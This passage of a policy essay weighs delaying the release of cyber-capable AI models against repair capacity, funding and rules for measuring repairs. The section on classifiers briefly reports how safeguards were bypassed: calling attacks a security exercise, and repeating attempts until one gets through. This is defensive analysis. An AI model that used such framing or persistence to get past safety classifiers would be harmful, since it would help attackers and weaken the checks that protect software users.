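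But people don't necessarily use extra time to prepare. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from greatly accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that political infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. Premise 4 is well supported for the large vendors that had Mythos Preview, but doubtful for volunteer projects unless the hold comes with money, staff or better ways of choosing what to fix.

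### Who pays for a delay

A lab that restricts a model has to decide whom to protect first. Anthropic chose its launch partners, all American companies or organisations, for the importance of their software. This is easy to defend, since fixing a flaw in Windows or Chrome protects users everywhere, including in countries where Anthropic offers no service. But people who use other manufacturers' products benefit much less. They had no say in the choice, and most will never know that their router's maker was left out.

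Mosk compares the restriction to an export control because it distributes a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, although a private company imposed it. The restriction also left independent researchers, many of whom earn rewards for valid reports, competing with vendors' teams that had a better tool. Some of these researchers turned to products that the model hadn't reached. Attackers could do the same, though there is no evidence yet that they have.

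Advocates of open models object to this kind of selection in principle. Z.ai argues that cyber defence tools should reach open-source developers and small teams, not just a few partners of the companies with closed models, according to Baptista and Chen. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, points to his own company, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. He says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

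Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in the same article, considers this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. The two sides mostly have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, so it loses a lot when a lab withholds one. A hospital with old equipment and two IT staff probably wouldn't use the model even if it were free, but criminals might use it against the hospital. Many more organisations are like the hospital, although companies like Hugging Face may do much of the work of protecting them.

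Selective access also gives the lab power that outsiders can't easily check. Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking the public to "trust us" about its count of flaws, and the same complaint applies here. If a lab knows of thousands of weaknesses and decides who hears about them first, people need a way to tell whether it chose by need or commercial interest. The lab can reduce the unfairness by sharing findings with projects that don't have the model, as Anthropic does with its scanning service, but it still decides which projects to scan.

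A delay can do even more harm outside security. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not train specifically to find flaws, and the ability came from better reasoning about code. If Anthropic had withheld the whole model until maintainers caught up, scientists, teachers and ordinary programmers would have gone without it too. Nobody has a good estimate of what they would have lost, but with hundreds of millions of potential users, even a small benefit per person could add up to more than the damage prevented by a few months' delay. Premise 5 is therefore the weakest of the five if the lab withholds the entire model, and much stronger if it withholds only the model's ability to find and exploit flaws.

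### Calculating the value of a delay

An invented example shows how premises 3, 4 and 5 interact. Suppose the flaws in the world's software represent 100 units of danger. Once attackers have a strong model, the damage they do each month equals the danger left at the start of that month. If the lab releases the model to everyone at once, defenders use it too and remove 10 units a month. Damage is 100 in the first month, 90 in the second and so on, for a total of 550 over ten months.

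Now suppose the lab waits four months, then gives everyone the model, and defenders start removing 10 units a month. The total depends on how much defenders repair during the wait and whether attackers are idle during it. The last column assumes that attackers use weaker public models to do a quarter of the damage.

| Danger removed per month during the wait | Total damage if attackers are idle | Total damage if attackers have weaker models |
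|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 650 |
| 5 units | 360 | 453 |
| 10 units | 210 | 295 |

If defenders repair nothing during the wait, it at best postpones the same 550 units of damage by four months. If attackers have weaker models in the meantime, the wait increases the total, because they keep doing damage while nothing is repaired. The delay breaks even when defenders remove about 2.4 units a month, roughly a quarter of what they would remove with the model. Any loss outside security raises that threshold. If waiting deprives everyone else of the equivalent of 25 units a month, the 453 in the table becomes 553, slightly worse than the 550 from releasing at once.

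The argument therefore depends on the ratio of how fast defenders repair flaws without the model to how fast they would repair them with it. For volunteer maintainers who already have hundreds of reports, this ratio is probably close to one, because they are limited by time and finding more flaws doesn't give them more of it. Delay does these projects little harm. For a company with paid engineers and no access, the ratio is lower. Mosk's main estimate is that access more than doubled disclosures, so if disclosures are a fair stand-in for repairs, firms without the model repaired flaws a little under half as fast as firms with it. In the example, that ratio would still justify the wait, but not with the additional loss of 25 units a month.

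The gain may also be modest where repair is slow. At the dashboard's rate of 3.2 patches a day, maintainers clear about 2.2 percent of the backlog each month and would need almost four years to finish. If the model's release wouldn't change that rate, and attackers again do a quarter as much damage before the release, a four-month delay prevents about an eighth of the total damage, because it prevents only some of the harm in the first four months. Doubling the rate of repair would cut the total by about half without any delay.

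In the example, defenders steadily remove dangerous flaws and no new ones appear. If programmers keep adding them, a slower release can only postpone the damage, which is worthwhile only if someone is building better defences in the meantime.

### Can classifiers replace the delay?

Anthropic tried to avoid most of these drawbacks with Fable 5, whose classifiers pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. If the classifiers work, scientists and programmers don't have to wait and attackers still lack the capability, which answers most of the objection to premise 5.

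There is some evidence that such safeguards can work. Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways to bypass several models' safeguards. Their attacks succeeded 64 to 100 percent of the time against GLM-5.3 and never against the Claude models with safeguards. Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, but they had described the work as a security exercise, which a criminal could also do.

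However, determined attackers will try many times. If a technique gets past a classifier in 1 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Persistence is less useful than this suggests, because one answer isn't a finished attack and the lab can ban an account that keeps trying. But a lab that relies on classifiers needs to watch for repeated attempts as well as block individual requests. Lbath and colleagues found no measured effect on misuse from a related practice, checking users' identities.

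Classifiers also block volunteers who are checking their own code, so the lab still has to decide whom to verify and how fast. This leaves a much narrower question about pacing, which is when to give more people the unrestricted version. Delaying that access barely affects the general public. It harms defenders who would have used the unrestricted version, and the lab can reduce that harm by verifying more people.

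None of this works once a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer no longer controls the model and, as AISI points out, users can often remove its training to refuse. For an open-weight model, delaying release is the only one of these protections the developer can apply effectively, and it ends permanently when the weights are released.

### If only one lab waits

A lab controls when it releases its model, but attackers get the capability as soon as anyone releases a comparable model without effective safeguards. If one lab waits twelve months and a rival's open model arrives after five, the last seven months of waiting keep little from attackers, while defenders still go without the lab's model. Waiting can therefore delay attackers by at most the length of the lab's lead. A lab in second place gains nothing by waiting if the leader has already released an unrestricted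 model.

The lead can be very short. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Defenders kept their head start because OpenAI also restricted what the public could do with its model. If OpenAI had released it without safeguards, Anthropic's restraint would have gained defenders weeks instead of months. The four months defenders got in 2026 therefore depended on restraint by at least two labs.

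Restraint by some labs can also benefit less restrained ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, within days of the US government order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that tighter American restrictions make open models more attractive, especially as developers could get similar coding ability for as little as a quarter of the price. Some people who switch will be defenders, but any criminals who switch will get a model with weak safeguards or none. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described Chinese labs as pushing ahead while some American labs slowed down. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise the task.

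Still, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to evaluate the model's safety. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting controls at OpenAI and Anthropic. wolfSSL needed about two weeks to fix one flaw, and at the dashboard's rate, two weeks would allow about 45 repairs. The delay at least shows that a company committed to open weights will accept a short wait, but not that Anthropic's example persuaded Z.ai.

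A lone lab also can't know how long its lead will last. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 arrived in less than three. If defenders had planned a year of repairs and left the hardest systems until last, those systems would still have been exposed when it arrived. Lbath and colleagues advise anyone with early access to scan their most exposed code first, which makes sense however long the lead lasts.

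## Rules that tie release to capacity, and the alternatives

None of the labs' release conditions in 2026 depended on repairs, so a lab that wanted to wait for repairs would need a new kind of rule. It would have to decide what to measure, who measures it, what level is good enough, when to stop waiting regardless, and what to do if repairs never reach that level.

Under one hypothetical rule, a lab limits the unrestricted version of its model to vetted users until the maintainers of 50 widely used programs have released fixes for 90 percent of the critical flaws the model finds in them. An outside body runs the searches and checks the fixes. If the maintainers haven't reached 90 percent after six months, the lab widens access anyway, with a month's warning to operators.

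### Choosing a measure and a threshold

A lab that waited for backlogs to stop growing before releasing a model might wait forever. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, studied the queues of ordinary bug reports at several software organisations. About 94 percent of the sampled reports to Apache projects, and nearly all of those to Mozilla's core components, joined a queue where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. Overload is normal in these projects, so it can't be used to tell whether a model is too dangerous to release.

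A threshold for critical flaws is more realistic, because maintainers can fix those first. Stucke replayed Apache's history with the most severe items first and estimated that critical ones would have waited 227 fewer days, with no extra staff. For Mozilla, the estimated reduction was 59 days. In a separate model, reserving about a quarter of Apache's capacity for critical work cut the mean time to finish an item from 265 days to 137.5. Nobody has tried this in practice, and a few very slow cases pull up the mean. But if critical work takes four and a half months on average even with reserved capacity, many projects would miss a 90-day target.

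The share of machines with the fix installed tracks safety more closely than the other measures, but targets for it are the hardest to meet. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were already using, so a lab that waited for 90 percent installation would in effect be promising not to release the model.

### How people could game each measure

Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, uses the term "remediation coverage" for the share of known flaws that someone has fixed:

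coverage = flaws fixed / flaws identified

An organisation can raise this fraction by fixing more flaws or by identifying fewer. Suppose a lab's model has found 1,000 critical flaws and maintainers can fix 300 of them in 90 days. Coverage is 30 percent if the lab reports all 1,000, but it could be 86 percent if the lab reports only 350, which might pass the test. The software is no safer, and the maintainers don't know about the other 650 flaws.

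| Measure | How someone could improve the figure without improving security |
|---|---|
| Backlog of open reports | The lab searches less or keeps confirmed findings to itself. Maintainers close reports as "not a vulnerability". |
| Share of critical reports fixed in 90 days | The lab rates fewer flaws as critical, or sends reports mainly to fast vendors. Maintainers rush out patches that only stop the demonstration from working. |
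| Share of machines with the fix | The vendor counts only machines that check for updates, which leaves out old and disconnected ones. |

People can distort these figures without meaning to. In 2026, curl became stricter about what it would call a vulnerability, for good reasons, but under a rule that counted vulnerabilities this would have looked like progress. Anthropic's count of open reports leaves out the confirmed findings it hasn't yet managed to send.

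Sistany's remedy is to publish the coverage figure together with the scope and settings of the search that produced it. Readers could then tell when the number of flaws fell only because the search was narrower. Sistany would count a finding only after someone has confirmed it and removed duplicates, and would count a flaw as fixed only when it is gone from the shipped product, not when there is just a workaround.

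Even an accurate figure of 80 percent fixed can mislead, because the remaining 20 percent isn't a random sample. Sistany argues that people make the easy fixes first, which leaves more of the flaws that involve a program's basic design, and these are often the most useful to attackers. There are exceptions, such as memory errors in code that reads files from strangers, which are usually easy to fix and very valuable to attackers. Still, whoever applies the threshold should examine the remaining flaws, for instance by testing whether the model can exploit them.

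The lab shouldn't do this measuring alone, since it wants to release its model. It could deposit a hash of every finding with an outside body on the day it logs it, so that it couldn't quietly drop any later. But this wouldn't cover flaws the lab chose not to look for, so the outside body would have to run the searches itself, with a fixed list of programs and a fixed budget for each. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the US government launched in July, might be able to do this. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) lists CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department among its expected participants.

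Whoever does the measuring will hold a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws. Sistany points out that such a list is more useful to an attacker than the source code, because the work of finding and checking the flaws is already done. The measuring body could publish only totals and limit the details to the maintainers and as few other people as possible.

### A fixed head start for defenders

The simplest alternative is a fixed release date. The lab gives vetted defenders the model and announces that wider access will follow in, say, five months. Because the date is fixed, the lab gains nothing by hiding flaws, companies can plan their hiring, and nobody has to agree on what counts as critical. The drawback is that the lab widens access on that date even if defenders haven't used the time well.

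A capacity-linked rule with an end date gives defenders a head start that can end early. How often it would end early depends on the rule's scope. At the rate shown on Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers would fix about 9 percent of all open reports in four months, so a rule that covered all of them would always run to its end date. A rule limited to critical flaws in 50 well-supported programs might be met sooner. Without an end date, the slowest maintainer on the list could block the release indefinitely. Since open-weight models have been arriving four to seven months behind the leading closed models, an end date much later than that is hard to justify.

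The best argument for tying release to repairs is that it gives the lab a reason to pay for them. A company that could release two months earlier by hiring 50 engineers to help maintainers would probably consider it. The same incentive tempts the lab to search less, so outside measurement is very important. If no outside body can run the searches, a fixed head start with published repair figures seems better, because the lab would gain less by making the figures look good.

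### Limiting the number of reports

Measures that don't change the release date mostly affect the reports maintainers receive. A lab can limit how many reports it sends each project, as Anthropic tries to do and as some maintainers have asked. But if a project can handle five reports a month and a lab has found 60 flaws, the last reports arrive about a year after discovery.

A limit by one lab also does little when many people are searching. Poireault reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. If seven labs each limited themselves to ten reports a month, OpenSSL would still get 70. Labs would need a shared limit, or at least a shared list for removing duplicates before anyone contacts the project.

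It is better to limit the hours of work that reports create for maintainers than the number of reports. Trail of Bits' public list for its Patch the Planet programme includes more than 200 reports on scapy, a tool for analysing network traffic, nearly all with links to proposed fixes. Under a limit of ten reports a month, delivering them would take more than a year and a half. A maintainer might well prefer to get them all at once with fixes attached, and to choose the order, as curl's team did with Aisle's list of 160 bugs.

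A severity filter reports only the flaws that could do serious harm. It would have held back curl's whole November batch, including the bugs worth fixing. It also depends on accurate severity ratings, and Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) warns that AI models rate everything as critical unless someone gives them guidance. The company had the most success when projects wrote a file, readable by AI tools, stating what they do and don't promise to protect against. The security documentation of PyCA, a group of cryptography libraries for Python, greatly reduced false alarms.

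Filtering also works only if maintainers act on the ratings. Stucke found that at Apache, priority labels predicted how fast people resolved items no better than chance. The labels predicted this better at Mozilla and much better at Red Hat, which has paid staff and a formal process for security fixes. Volunteers may reasonably fix whatever they understand best, so a lab that wants the worst flaw fixed first may have to send that flaw by itself.

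### Checking findings and writing the fixes

A lab can save maintainers more time by doing part of their work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, break down the cost of getting a flaw fixed. In simplified notation:

cost per accepted flaw = (G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

G is the cost of generating the reports, V is the cost of validating them, R is the cost of preparing tests and patches, and T is the cost of the maintainers' triage and review. N is the number of reports, and s is the share that are genuine vulnerabilities. When Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, it submitted 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, so s was about 20 percent, or one accepted vulnerability per 5.1 reports.

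Suppose a lab spends $10,000 to generate 100 reports, 20 of which describe genuine flaws. Validating a report takes an hour, writing a patch for a genuine flaw takes four, and the maintainers' review of that patch takes three. If everyone's time is worth $150 an hour, the total cost is $46,000, or $2,300 per genuine flaw. A lab that sends its raw reports pays only the $10,000 and leaves the volunteer maintainers 240 hours of work. If it validates the reports and writes the patches first, the total cost is the same, but the maintainers have only 60 hours of work.

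GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tested this approach in a pilot called Codename MDASH, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a solution before anyone contacted the maintainers. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

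The share fixed is more than twice that of the bulk programmes, but the comparison is skewed in the pilot's favour. All six projects had received money from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which also trains maintainers in security, and they included popular software such as Express and ImageMagick. For any release rule, it also matters whether all fixes count or only released ones. On the same day, a lab could have reported 56 percent by counting all 55 fixes or 14 percent by counting only the 14 that had been released.

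The checking took fairly little time. The team spent about two days per project on manual work, which comes to about an hour per report if one researcher did it each time, or about seven hours if all seven did. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient.

Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, works on a larger scale. An engineer spends a week on each selected project, finding and triaging bugs and submitting fixes. In the first week, Trail of Bits proposed 64 changes across 19 projects, and maintainers accepted 37. By November, according to Lbath and colleagues, the programme had reported 2,118 flaws and maintainers had fixed 506.

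Lbath and colleagues also report that maintainers merged 69 percent of the programme's patches. The rest were not necessarily rejected. A slightly earlier version of the dashboard showed that Trail of Bits had written 679 patches, of which 472 were merged and 207 were still open. The larger problem was that the programme, even with specialist staff and OpenAI's models, found bugs much faster than it wrote fixes for them. Of its 2,055 reports, 1,376, or two thirds, had no patch.

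Some maintainers don't need outsiders to write their patches. When Trail of Bits privately reported eight flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. A lab could ask each project's maintainers whether they want a patch, proof of the flaw, or just a description.

### Where AI-written patches need a person

AI models can now write good patches. In OpenAI's Defense Factory, an automated repair service for selected partners, engineers rolled back only 0.53 percent of the fixes, according to Lbath and colleagues. Maintainers have also merged every fix that one AI agent adapted for older versions of the Linux kernel, work that human maintainers often skip.

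Models did much worse in some earlier studies. *Why LLMs Fail* (March 2026) analysed 319 AI-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs. Just over half took the wrong approach to the repair, while only 13 percent failed to compile. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.83 for keeping the program working and 0.25 for removing the flaw. Newer models have improved on this, but the study shows that bad patches are hard to spot because the program still runs.

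Tests catch only the problems their writers thought of. Suppose a program crashes when someone opens a file with a very long name, and a model adds a line that rejects such names. The program no longer crashes and the tests pass, but users can no longer open their files with long names. The underlying mistake may also remain in another function. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) calls a fix that stops the demonstration from working but breaks part of a feature worse than no fix, because people then believe the problem is solved.

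People make this mistake too. In a pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing flaws with and without AI help, those working alone produced a "fake fix" in 2 of 16 attempts. A sensible comparison would therefore give both AI and human patches a human reviewer. A second model can help with a first check, though on one benchmark an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading of a fix only 85 percent of the time.

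A person who knows the project still has to decide what the program should do, whether a change will break something for its users, which old versions need the fix and when to release it. Sistany argues that these decisions cost more than writing the code, so cheaper patches won't speed up repair much. The argument is plausible, but Sistany knows of no published breakdown of costs that would settle it.

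### Scanning by the code's owner

Google's Chrome team has had success similar to Mozilla's with Firefox, fixing 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). One AI agent writes candidate patches, another picks the best, and others write tests before a developer reviews the result. The newsletter notes that Google did not publish how many fixes failed or caused new problems, so outsiders cannot judge the system's quality.

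Companies without Google's resources can buy something similar. Anthropic's Claude Security uses the lab's public models to scan a company's code and suggest patches. Businesses used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

However, the owner of a system can't always repair it. Quincy Castro, head of security at Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities they are "not equipped to fix". Banks' systems contain a lot of open-source code, and the volunteer who wrote the flawed code may have to handle reports from every bank that ran the same search.

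Scanning by owners also depends on access, because maintainers can't search their own code with a model the lab has withheld unless the lab verifies them or runs the search for them. This measure therefore works best when maintainers get early access, and worst when the lab delays release to everyone for a long time.

### How good the evidence is

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences by the evidence that they work. They called the evidence strong only if people outside the company selling the defence had measured better security in large-scale use, and others or several years of data had confirmed it. It was moderate if there was some measured result on real software from more than a vendor alone, and weak otherwise. These are some of the grades:

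| Defence | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Programming languages that prevent memory errors | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20 percent in 2025 |
| Scanning one's own code | Moderate | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes |
| AI patches with human review | Moderate | Maintainers merged 69 percent of one programme's patches |
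| Installing updates by default | Moderate | Half of vulnerable machines had the fix after 27 days, compared with 41 for manual updates |
| Requiring proof with each report | Weak | Two reward programmes adopted it, with no measured effect |
| Isolating systems that get no updates | Weak | Official advice only |
| Restricting access to models | Weak | Labs check identities, with no measured effect on misuse |

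A measure with a weak grade may still work, but nobody has measured its benefit well. Restricting a model is especially hard to evaluate because the attacks it prevents leave no record. Safer languages have a strong grade, but the evidence comes mostly from new code, so they offer little immediate help with the old flaws that AI is now finding. None of the studies tested a defence against attackers who use AI. Even so, measures that help owners find and fix flaws have better grades than those that control who has the model.

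### Three kinds of recipient

The same measure can help one recipient and be useless to another, so this table compares a volunteer project, a large vendor fixing its own code, and a device, such as a home router, whose maker no longer issues updates.

| Measure | Volunteer project | Large vendor | Device without updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release waits for repairs | Likely to miss the threshold without paid help | Can meet it, especially with early access | Can never meet it |
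| Fixed head start | Useful if findings and help arrive in the meantime | Very useful with early access | Gives owners time to replace or isolate it |
| Limit on reports | Protects the maintainer's time | Rarely needed | No effect on the flaw |
| Severity filter | Saves time but hides smaller bugs | Vendor can sort findings itself | Shows which devices to replace first |
| Tested fix with each report | Saves hours of work | Saves some work | Nobody can install it |
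| Paid review | Helps if the reviewer knows the code | Vendor can pay its own staff | Can't repair the device |
| Scanning by the owner | Works if the maintainer has time | Works best here | Finds flaws nobody will fix |

The router is the hardest case for any rule that waits for repairs. If the rule counts such devices, the lab can never release the model, but if it leaves them out, the lab can meet its target while millions of households remain exposed. The solution is to count them separately and judge them by a different standard, such as whether someone has warned their owners and offered a replacement.

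How much a head start helps these owners depends on how quickly they act. If they replace a tenth of the old devices each year, a six-month delay reduces the number exposed by about 5 percent. Internet providers could do more in that time by blocking the connections an attacker would need, or by replacing the routers they rent to customers. A company with an old machine on its factory floor can disconnect it from the internet. Reporting a flaw privately does little here because the maker no longer supports the device, while publishing it alerts attackers as well as owners. A warning that names the device without describing the flaw is probably the best compromise, though an attacker with a strong model may be able to find the flaw from the name alone.

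### Who should pay

Most of the people who triage, fix and release open-source software are unpaid, according to *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that gives security grants. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the companies relying on that software should fund its repair, since they have a direct interest in it.

There is also a case for charging the labs. Their models greatly increase the number of reports, and the labs earn money from those models, though the labs didn't create the flaws. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert's time costs $100 to $250 an hour. If checking a report and working out a fix takes one to seven hours, as in the MDASH pilot, doing this for all 4,458 open reports on Anthropic's dashboard would cost about $0.4 million to $8 million, not counting the maintainers' own time. Anthropic offered Glasswing partners up to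 $100 million in usage credits, so it seems easily able to afford a serious contribution to repairs.

The way a lab pays matters as much as the amount. A fee for each report would give the lab a reason to report fewer flaws, as would a release rule based on the backlog. A fee based on revenue from the model would avoid this problem. An independent fund could distribute the money, so that a maintainer could criticise a lab without risking their income. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on review, patches and fixes for old versions than on finding more flaws.

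Existing funds are small or have other priorities. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives each project $10,000, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. At $150 an hour, that buys 67 hours of work. At four hours per report, curl would have used up those hours in less than two days during its October peak. Alpha-Omega has paid for a project that sends fixes along with its bug reports, which maintainers "highly valued", according to OpenSSF's *Finding And Fixing Bugs in Open Source Software at Scale*. IBM and Red Hat have put $5 billion behind Lightwell, but it concentrates on the software that Red Hat's business customers use.

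For commercial products, the maker should bear the cost. Sistany points out that a company that ships a product with known flaws has information its customers lack, so the price doesn't reflect the risk. The router's owner lacks that information and also has to buy the new router. A law or contract requiring the maker to fund updates for a stated number of years would put the cost on the party that chose the design and set the price. It would come too late for devices already abandoned. Governments or internet providers may have to pay for those, if anyone does.

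Money can't always buy repairs quickly. Stucke estimated how much more of their critical work five software organisations could handle if teams could borrow spare capacity from others with the right expertise. The share would rise by 85 percentage points in one organisation and not at all in another. Where only two people understand the code, a fund should start by paying those two to work on it during the day.
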